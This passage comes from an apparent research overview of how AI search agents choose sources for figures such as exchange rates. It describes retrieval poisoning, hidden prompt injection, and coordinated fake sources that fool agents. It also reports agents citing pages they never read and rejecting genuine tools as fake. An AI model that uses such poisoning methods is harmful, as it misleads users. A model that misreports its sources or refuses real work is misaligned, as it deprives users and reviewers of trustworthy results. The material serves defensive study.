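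The 68% does not measure the effect of the name alone. The agents' own choices determined which sources counted as favoured, and a source could earn that label through qualities missing from the list of requirements, such as clearer descriptions. Two further experiments separate the name from the item:

- **Hiding the source.** The team removed names and addresses from the same lists of results and then restored them. On average, restoring them raised the scores of favoured sources by 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models in this comparison, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change.
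- **Relabelling the item.** The team took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped their sources, leaving the titles and text alone. Every model chose an item more often under the favoured source. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products and 9 to 21 for papers. For hotels it ranged from 2.5 to 24 points, and not all of those differences were statistically significant.

The relabelling result is the strongest evidence that a source's identity changes an agent's choice. It also makes the weight agents give to an address a practical concern, because an impersonator can imitate an address.

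### Two possible causes and several remedies

Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the preference. The first is that models learn a shortcut during training. If one shop's products are usually better, a model may learn to pick that shop's products without checking them.

To test this, the team trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose it 70% to 75% of the time, even though the test products were equally good. When it had the better product in only 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. After balanced training, they chose it about half the time. Balanced training also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon, reducing how often the models chose it from 54%–63% to 50%–52%.

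So training of this kind can create a preference, though the experiment can't show that commercial models acquired theirs this way. Khan and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation by counting how often the names of news outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the models' rankings.

The second explanation is missing information. When a user set a price limit and the search result gave no price, agents sometimes justified their choice on the grounds that the shop was usually cheap. Song and colleagues tried three changes with pairs of equally suitable products, one from a favoured shop and one from an avoided shop: adding the same acceptable price to both products, stating in the prompt that the shop's address had no relation to price, or stating that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows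 the share of choices that went to the favoured shop after each change.

| Model | No change | Same price added | "No relation" prompt | "Usually cheap" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

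Adding the price changed Tulu's choices a lot and Qwen's very little, so missing prices can be only part of the explanation. The "usually cheap" prompt worked on every model, but it replaced one assumption about a shop with another that may be just as unfounded. The prompt's writer also has to know which shop the model avoids. Even with that prompt, Qwen chose the favoured shop about 74% of the time.

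Both studies found that telling a model to disregard the source had little effect. Specific criteria worked better. In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. It picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt asked for a low price. This suggests that, for an external fact, "use the London price" should work better than "be impartial about sources", though neither study tested an instruction like that. Even a clear criterion may not settle every choice, since the model still didn't pick the cheapest seller 30% of the time when asked for a low price.

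### Official and unofficial figures

Neither of these studies required agents to find a fee, a rate or a threshold. Liu and colleagues came closest, with 4,097 multiple-choice questions on topics such as fees, deadlines and eligibility, drawn from 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Unlike most tests of source quality, theirs defines authority by jurisdiction. Only federal websites count as authoritative for a question about a federal programme, while city, state and federal websites all count for a question about San Francisco.

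On average, 63% to 71% of the pages that a model cited for a question met this test. More accurate models did not clearly do better on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 78.3%, but was in the group that cited official pages less often, while GPT-5.4-mini ranked seventh and was in the group that cited them more often. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

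Most of the models' mistakes happened before they retrieved the official page. In 34.5% of the failures, on average, the model had not searched, and in another 37.6% it had searched but not retrieved the page that contained the answer. In roughly a quarter, the model had retrieved the right page but still answered wrongly, although it could answer correctly when given that page directly. All the models used the same search service, so another service might give different proportions. Newer models have also since surpassed the ones tested.

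The jurisdiction test is still lenient. Any federal page passes it for a question about San Francisco, although a federal agency doesn't normally set a city's parking fees. A government address is better evidence of authority than a famous name, but it doesn't establish that the office that published the page decides the matter in question.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources models favour when sources disagree. It gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events, with each pair differing in one detail, such as a budget or a date. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not rely on facts from their training. Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, with individuals and social media accounts last.

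Repetition could overturn this order. When the table from a social media account appeared twice, the models favoured its value over the government's, even though the second copy came from the same account. When two accounts appeared above a single table, the models mostly still favoured the government's value. They apparently responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. A prompt asking them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in one small model.

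This matters for exchange rates because many websites republish the same figure. An old rate could appear five times in the search results and the official rate only once. However, the models in this experiment were fairly old and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. An agent that can open the pages and compare their dates might do better.

Technical detail can also make a weak source look strong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models weighed four sources, one of which disagreed with the others. Adding a valid method and statistics to that source's claim moved it from least to most influential. Adding impossible statistics had almost the same effect, although all six models criticised that version of the claim when they reviewed it alone. A currency website that explains its method at length might therefore outweigh an official page that gives only the number.

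### Reputation and standing

A preference for well-known institutions helps when the main danger is an inaccurate page. It would probably steer an agent away from the currency website that reversed the euro rate and towards the ECB. But the ECB's reputation doesn't give it the authority to set the rate for the US customs entry.

The medical journal result is somewhat encouraging because it shows that models can adjust to context. An agent that knows it is preparing a customs entry may well look for the customs rate. But the models in that test matched a journal's field to a paper's topic, which they could have learned to do from public text. The clause that names the London copper price is in one firm's contract, so an agent can follow it only if someone gives it the contract.

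The percentages from the two source-preference studies should not be applied to rates and definitions. Several hotels can suit the same traveller, and two articles can cover the same event equally well, but sources for a rate give different numbers, which may prompt an agent to check why. Song and colleagues' agents also had to choose from snippets alone, whereas an agent looking up a rate can often open the page and read the date and the disclaimer.

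The missing-price result seems the most likely to carry over. A snippet that gives an exchange rate often leaves out its purpose or as-of date, just as the shopping results left out the price, and a model may fill the gap with assumptions about the source. This inference needs a direct test in which agents choose between two accurate rates, only one of which is valid for the entry. The problem may persist in newer models, since Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in the newer models within the Qwen and Llama families.

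Developers can avoid much of this by choosing the source in advance. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund system that uses a language model only to turn a question into a structured query. The query goes to an official statistical agency's data service, which returns the published figure. In the team's tests, general chatbots often gave plausible but incorrect figures.

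This removes the search ranking and the competition between names, but the model still has to query the right series and period. As Nellis pointed out to Research Live, there are many different measures of GDP. Someone also has to draw up an approved source list that specifies which agency's figures count for which purpose.

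## Planting false facts where agents look

The wrong entries described so far were accidents, but someone can also cause one on purpose, for example by publishing a false copper price for an agent to find. Retrieval poisoning means placing or altering content so that an AI system finds it and treats it as evidence. A supplier whose price follows an index would have an obvious motive to do this.

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web for an invented fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices for a health bracelet, as Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*.

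### False facts and hidden commands

Unlike prompt injection, retrieval poisoning needs no command for the model to obey. The agent only has to read the page and believe it.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of text hidden in web pages where software would read it but a human visitor would not see it. One ordered the agent to recommend a product, and the other gave made-up evidence in the product's favour. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 1 of 44 tasks with the hidden order and in 8 of 44 with the hidden evidence. Most of the 13 models tested resisted both, so the difference is clear only for Gemini 3 Flash.

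### One bad page among real results

A larger test supports the same conclusion. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. For each case, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, and the team added it to the end of the real results from the agent's first search. The agent failed if its answer showed the harm the page was meant to cause.

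The team tested 17 models in September and November 2025. They included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and several versions of Qwen3, all of which now have successors. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest failure rate, 90.5%, when it was given the results of a single search. It did better when it could run up to three searches of its own, and better still in a "deep research" set-up, which splits a question into parts, searches for each and reviews the results.

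| How GPT-4.1-mini searched | Failures, prompt injection | Failures, misinformation | Failures, all five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, results supplied | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Up to three searches of its own | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

Deep research almost eliminated failures from planted commands, but the model still accepted most of the false claims. Stronger models did much better overall. When the models ran their own searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 4.6% of cases, and GPT-5 had no prompt injection failures but remained vulnerable to other risks.

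These percentages do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because every test included a bad page and the team kept only cases in which the page had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Bad pages also turn up without anyone planting them. GPT-4.1 judged that 4.3% of a separate sample of 8,933 top search results came from content farms or similar sites. Dong and colleagues also describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after ChatGPT gave him code from an unreliable page on the software-sharing site GitHub and the code exposed his private key.

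Warning the agent about unreliable websites helped little. Screening the results first with GPT-4.1-mini cut failures by roughly half, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The model could therefore identify many of these pages when screening was its only task, but it often accepted their claims when answering a question.

### Sources that only look independent

A careful clerk who doubts a figure looks for a second source. An attacker can supply that one too.

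In a June 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked agents to recommend products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the top search results with planted pages. A single page made to look like an institution's got its product recommended in 14.2% of cases on average. Three pages that agreed, and seemed to come from different kinds of publisher, succeeded in 24.8%. When later pages also cited earlier ones, the rate was 37.2%. Across all types of attack, success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

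The team then varied the number of agreeing sources for Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. A source's position in the results made almost no difference, and neither did repeating the same source. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that older models favoured a value more when the same social media account repeated it. Gemini 3 Flash may be better at discounting copies, but it still treated three differently named sources as independent when one attacker had written everything.

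Websites that republish the ECB's rates create the same problem without an attacker. If the figure they copied was wrong, their agreement would make the error look well supported.

An agent's opinion of its own answer is little help in detecting manipulation. On the consumer technology tasks, models gave their own successfully manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while another model that did not know whether an attack had taken place gave them 0.30. Some attacks that counted as failures still influenced the answer. When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product moved noticeably towards what the attacker wanted.

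### When caution goes too far

The two most resistant models in that study seem to have resisted the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that some sources looked coordinated and answered from the others. The attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.4-mini, which searched little and apparently relied on what it had learned in training. That approach would not work for newer facts, such as the current day's exchange rate.

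Chen and colleagues also asked both models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the team planted three pages that gave matching accounts of an invented add-on, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the add-on and gave the command to install it in all ten scenarios.

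Ten scenarios are too few to give a reliable rate, and the excessive caution may be limited to a few cases. Claude did not reject another agent framework or a set of ordinary developer tools when the search results were clean. It also stopped rejecting OpenClaw when the task involved only reading information. But a firm that chooses a model only for its resistance to attack could get one that rejects genuine facts. If an agent dismisses a new tax threshold as suspicious and keeps last year's, the record is wrong even though nobody attacked it.

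### Pages that anyone can edit

Agents already read many pages that anyone can add text to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, so an attacker does not have to build a website and get it to rank well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured agents' use of such pages in May 2026 by running 176 questions through three openly available research systems. The questions covered 11 topics, including investments, restaurants and cancelling subscriptions. The same editable pages often came up for different questions on a topic, so one altered page could affect many answers.

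To test this, the team added a short passage promoting an invented product or business to one such page per topic. They changed only the copy that the agent received, so nothing false appeared on the live web.

| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | Reports naming it, when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
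| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51%, shown in the last column, covers only runs that retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, about a fifth to a third of the reports repeated the planted claim. When the agents saw only search snippets, a passage about a sentence long was enough. When they read whole threads, a longer passage still worked in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved it, although it made up less than 4% of the text.

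There are two reasons not to apply these rates to current agents looking up official figures. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model, and the team chose topics on which people often consult forums. Commercial products also differ in how often they cite user-generated pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The team did not attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false content.

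People are already attempting this kind of manipulation. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were targeting the forum and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM with a planted snippet, and 10% of the reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

Screening for strange language would tend to remove real posts and keep the planted ones, which were more fluent. Blocking eight user-generated sites stopped the attack in Co-STORM, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The team warns that this score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That loss hardly matters for official records, because facts such as customs rates can be found without forum threads. Blocking is therefore a better defence for official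 records than for restaurant recommendations, though it doesn't stop an attacker who sets up a separate site.

### How far cross-checking helps

Newer agents search repeatedly and compare what they find, which should make a single planted page less dangerous. Breadcrumbing, an August 2026 study, found that further searches often dilute the influence of one planted page (cited in Luo, Chen and colleagues' November 2026 survey, *Security of Deep Research Agents*).

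The survey's own experiment also supports this. The team invented products in 20 categories, wrote honest reviews of them, and added three pages that falsely promoted the third-best product. The agents, which used Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, read at least one planted page in every run. But they chose the promoted product in none of 100 runs when there were 18 honest pages on the category, and in 6 of 100 when there were only six.

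Cross-checking helps only if the agent keeps searching. Dong and colleagues allowed GPT-4.1-mini up to three, six or nine searches. When the model could stop early, it failed in about 74% of cases regardless of the limit. When it had to use every search, it failed in 50% of cases with three searches, 44% with six and 37% with nine. A firm can impose a similar rule without waiting for a better model.

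An attacker with enough control over search results can defeat repeated searching. According to Luo and colleagues, the Breadcrumbing attack succeeded much more often when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support one another. To do that, an attacker needs far more control than publishing a page provides, such as control of a compromised search service.

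The September 2026 study by Bi and colleagues tested some of the most recent models. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions using a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. The number of planted pages stayed the same while their quality varied. At the lowest quality level, the pages only asserted that a brand was good, and at the highest they included ratings, certificates and test reports that seemed to confirm it. The table shows how often four of the agents endorsed an invented brand after seeing a planted page, with and without a prompt urging caution.

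| Model | Bare claims | Apparent confirmation | Bare claims, cautious prompt | Apparent confirmation, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |

Apparent confirmation fooled Claude Opus 4.8 about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a perfect 0.0% in the June study. The two tests are hard to compare because Bi and colleagues counted even a mild endorsement, such as calling a brand "worth considering", and excluded runs in which the agent never saw a planted page. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat one perfect score as proof that a model or its successors can't be fooled.

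The agents rarely checked a brand properly, which the team defined as searching for it specifically and then reading a new page that nobody had planted. They did so in about 2% of the runs in which they had seen a planted page, or 17% with the cautious prompt. With the cautious prompt, an agent visibly accepted a brand and then checked it properly in 23 runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of them. The paper concludes that checking rarely leads to correction, but proper checks usually did in this small group, so the problem seems to be that agents made too few of them.

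Letting the model reason before answering also made it less likely to endorse an invented brand. Without the cautious prompt, reasoning reduced Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement rate from 50.3% to 34.2% of runs, and Kimi-K3's from 47.8% to 38.1%.

### Misleading an agent about the question

Comparing sources can show whether they agree on a value, but all of them may be answering the wrong question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested this by adding pages that correctly answered questions close to the one the agent had to answer. The pages had to compete with real results for a place in the list. Luo and colleagues report that the pages lowered the agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points, although nothing in them was false. For the euro invoice, a page with the correct ECB rate would be this kind of distraction if customs rules required another rate.

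Luo and colleagues also changed the standard by which agents judged the products. The planted pages described an invented measure of quality, claimed that most reviewers overlooked it, and reported that the third-best product scored highest on it. The agents chose that product in 16 of 100 runs with many honest pages and in 28 of 100 with few, compared with 0 and 6 when the planted pages praised the product directly. In most runs, the agents searched for the invented measure on their own.

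A detector for prompt injection caught every page that contained a command but none of the pages with planted false facts. Telling the agents to verify claims reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 8.8% in the two models used for the main comparison. But with that instruction, the agents picked the best product only 86.2% of the time when there was no attack, down from 100%, mostly because they declined to choose.

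A similar attack on a ledger might plant a false statement about which exchange rate applies, without changing the rates themselves. If a page wrongly claimed that imports must use the month-end rate, an agent could fetch that rate from the proper issuer, confirm it exactly and still make a wrong entry. This is an inference from a shopping experiment with a simple agent, whose models answered without extended reasoning, but it suggests that firms need to protect the rule that selects a source as carefully as the value that comes from it.

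### Rates, thresholds and opinions

None of these experiments planted a false exchange rate or tax threshold, so their success rates don't directly apply to such facts. A well-known rate should be harder to poison than an opinion about the best antivirus software, which has no official answer to check against. The rate has one correct value for a given date and purpose, and the issuer publishes it on a site that an attacker normally can't edit. Ordinary software can compare the agent's figure with the issuer's without judging whether a page seems credible.

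This protection works only if the agent, or a program that checks its work, consults the issuer. Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions about government services often did not retrieve the official page. An agent that takes the euro rate from a search snippet is no better protected than one looking for a restaurant.

An obscure threshold, such as one town's limit for a fee exemption, may be easier to poison than an opinion. Perhaps only two or three pages mention it, and the official one may be a scanned document that search engines rank badly. A planted page could then be the only one the agent reads. *SAFESEARCH* includes similar questions among its misinformation cases, such as whether a new migraine drug called Neurozap damages the liver. The drug is fictitious, so genuine pages would contain little to contradict a false claim about it.

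Luo and colleagues measured the effect of thin coverage more directly in their test with the invented quality measure. With fewer honest pages, the attack's success rate rose from 22.5% to 47.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 2.5% to 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but stayed at 30% for Kimi-K3.

A false number is also less likely to raise suspicion than promotional text. Promotional text has to argue for a product, and a model may notice the tone, but a false threshold can be a single plausible figure in a plain table. If it differs only slightly from last year's, it will look like a routine update. The model can't tell from memory whether the figure is false when the real threshold may also have changed since its training.

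An agent can avoid most of this risk for common rates by querying the issuer's data service, as the IMF's StatGPT does, but many local fees and limits have no such service. For those, the agent should at least record how many independent sources it found for the figure, counting copies as one, so that a reviewer can see when it found only one.

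## Whether a citation shows where a fact came from

A reviewer who doubts a figure will usually start with its citation, the link or reference that the agent gives as its source. A citation can mislead even if nobody has planted a false page. It has to pass four tests:

1. The source exists.
2. The source supports the claim. For a figure, this means that the reader finds the same value for the same date and in the same unit.
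3. The model relied on the source when it made the claim.
4. The source is the right one for the purpose.

A citation to an invented source fails all four tests, but a citation to a real one may fail only some. If an agent recalls a tax threshold from its training and adds a link to the tax authority's page, the citation may fail only the reliance test. If it reads the ECB's exchange rate, copies it correctly and cites the ECB in a US customs entry, the citation fails only the purpose test.

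Researchers use the word "faithful" for both support and reliance, so two papers that report "citation faithfulness" may have measured different things.

### Counting supported claims

The usual score for support is a ratio:

support rate = cited claims that their sources support ÷ all cited claims

Suppose an agent fills in ten exchange rates and adds links to eight of them. A reviewer checks the links and finds the right figure on six of the pages, so the support rate is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Some researchers also count claims that lack a needed citation, which lowers the score to 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. If only three of the six supported rates come from the institution named in the company's rules, then only three of the ten entries have a citation that both supports the figure and follows those rules.

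Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used the first ratio to test a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote research briefs on 63 topics, each taken from a published paper. The right sources for each brief were the papers cited in that published paper. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source, its support rate was 0.58 both with the right papers and with search results. But it cited only about 40% of the right papers when it used search results, compared with 60% when it received them directly. A support rate therefore can't show whether an agent chose the right sources.

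The model's support rate also fell when it received only 400 characters per source, to 0.45 with the search results and 0.37 with the right papers.

### Invented and dead links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) measured how often cited links are dead. Their software requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages. The team classed a dead link as invented if it had no saved copy, since a saved copy meant the link had once led to a real page.

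Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links appeared to be invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates, with 18.5% dead and 13.3% apparently invented. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead and 3.5% apparently invented, so most of its dead links had once worked. A fresher search index would help with pages that have disappeared, but it can't stop a model from making up addresses.

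The team seems too confident in describing its rates for invented links as lower bounds, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved would count as invented. The models are also out of date. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a September study, found invented citations in only 1% to 2% of cases.

Rao and colleagues also built a tool, urlhealth, which labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models answered 435 questions with the tool available, so they could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again.

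| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. The tool also marked 10% to 20% of links as unknown, often because a website blocked automated visitors. Most of these were probably fine, since 89% of the 600 that the team opened in a real browser were live or merely blocked.

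A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of tools for checking legal references, describes an agent that could not find a 2006 court decision in the database CourtListener but later found a federal court filing that quoted the citation. A rule to delete every reference missing from one database would have removed this one. Repetition doesn't prove that a source is real, either. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes an earlier study that found the same fabricated reference in 16 independent papers.

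### What the cited page supports

Checking that a source exists is the easiest of the four tests to automate, but it misses many bad citations. *MagTrace* (2026) examined claims about the magnetic properties of materials. When a model answered without searching, 21 of the 122 cited abstracts that the team could check (17%) contradicted the claim, although all 21 papers were real. With a single search, the proportion fell to 5%.

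*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) reports a broader test of research agents. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. Someone who clicked a few links and saw relevant pages would think the claims were much better supported than they were.

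The scoring may have been somewhat harsh, because the team applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. Another language model judged whether the sources supported the sentences, although people reviewed a sample of its decisions.

The cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents did more research. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Dong and colleagues, however, found that extra searches made an agent less likely to accept a planted claim. Both effects are possible, since more pages can dilute a false claim while giving the model more chances to attach a claim to the wrong source. For a single figure, a sensible compromise is to compare several pages, choose one to cite,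 and open it again to confirm the value.

Agents often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 research reports from each of two recent models. GPT-5.6-Luna had opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, and their conclusions were often stronger than the full documents justified.

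The team then gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Making only one of these changes helped much less. The claims were broad research conclusions, which are easier to exaggerate than an exchange rate.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) is more relevant to changing figures because it measured how often answers were out of date. Answers based only on snippets were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. On one set of questions, the study classed 27 of 33 citations on stale answers as unfaithful, but only 6 of 694 on current ones. A mismatch between an answer and its citation may therefore be a sign that the value is out of date.

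A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, has the judging model assess the original citation and the truth of the claim separately. Finding other sources that confirm the claim doesn't make the original citation support it. A ledger could follow the same rule. If a second page confirms the rate, the figure can stay, but the entry needs a link to that page.

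### Where the mistake enters

In many research systems, some agents search and summarise, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems. They compared each sentence with everything the agent that wrote it had received. If that agent had represented its material correctly and kept the right citations, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the material.

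In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agents below it. Much of what the researcher agents wrote presumably never reached a final report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support. In the rest, it had a basis for the claim but relied on uncited text or omitted a citation. In one case, it paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but left out the note's link.

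A mistake from an earlier stage can be harder to see. One researcher agent wrote that large public pension investors held roughly 6% to 7% of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD report. The report did not support those figures, which came from other documents. The orchestrator then copied the figures and the link accurately, so a check on the orchestrator alone would have missed the mistake.

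The team tried two simple remedies on AI-Q. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave it original snippets instead of the researchers' summaries. Each raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from about 64.5% to just under 70%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points. The snippets still seem better for figures, since a number can be separated from its source each time text is summarized.

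### Citations added after the answer

Suppose an agent has to enter the FBAR threshold, which is $10,000. It runs a search that returns five pages, but it writes the figure it learned in training. Its instructions require a citation, so it cites the page that best matches its entry. A reviewer opens the page, finds the figure and approves the entry.

This is a post-rationalised citation, one attached to a statement that the model would have made without the cited source. The entry is correct for now, but if Congress changed the threshold and the page gave the new figure, the agent could still write 10,000. The reviewer's successful check did not rule this out.

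In law, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) addresses the same failure, in which a model cites a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. By swapping internal signals between the two runs, they could see which ones made the model start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the subject of the question, here Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the strongest influences. The researchers could even restore more than 90% of missing citations by amplifying certain components, with almost no effect on the answers. In this model, at least, answering and citing seem to be partly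 separate processes.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, November 2026) is especially relevant to official records because it measured reliance on a single value. The researchers took a number that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages should report the new number. If it repeated the original, it was using its memory.

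The models used their memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the team could classify. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. All six models were small and fairly old, so these rates may not hold for current agents. The largest Qwen model used its memory less often, 8.5% of the time, when the team moved dates by two to five years instead of 18 to 40. Thresholds often change by small amounts, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

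In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. A standard automatic support checker could not distinguish the two groups. The paper attributes this to models picking citations that agree with what they remember. That can't fully explain the result, because the team had removed the original number from every passage. Checking whether the number in the answer exactly matched the one in the cited passage would have caught these cases. In ordinary use, the remembered number and the one on the page usually match, so the same check would not show whether the model relied on the passage.

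An agent is less likely to rely on memory for new values. One Qwen model relied on memory for 13.2% of the values it could produce without any passages, and for 2.9% of the others. An agent can't remember an exchange rate published this morning, but it may well remember last year's tax threshold. A company could run a similar test on its own agent by putting a false threshold on a test page and checking whether the agent enters it.

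### Why rewarding correct answers doesn't help

Developers train some search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which software rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They compared three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three were trained from.

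Each model answered questions from five supplied passages and ended every sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. The original source was still available, so a model that had cited the passage it used should have cited it again.

In one case, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. The table shows how often citations changed in this way.

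| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On two of the Wikipedia sets, the base model moved about one citation in seven. The study found no detectable improvement in any of the trained agents. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did three percentage points worse. The study could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

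Training might leave citations as they were because of what the reward measures. Suppose an agent gives the right answer twice, once citing the passage it used and once citing another. Both attempts earn the same reward because the software checks only the answer, so training doesn't favour either one. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but not for citing the passage it had used. Better research could still have improved citations as a side effect, but the experiment found no sign of this.

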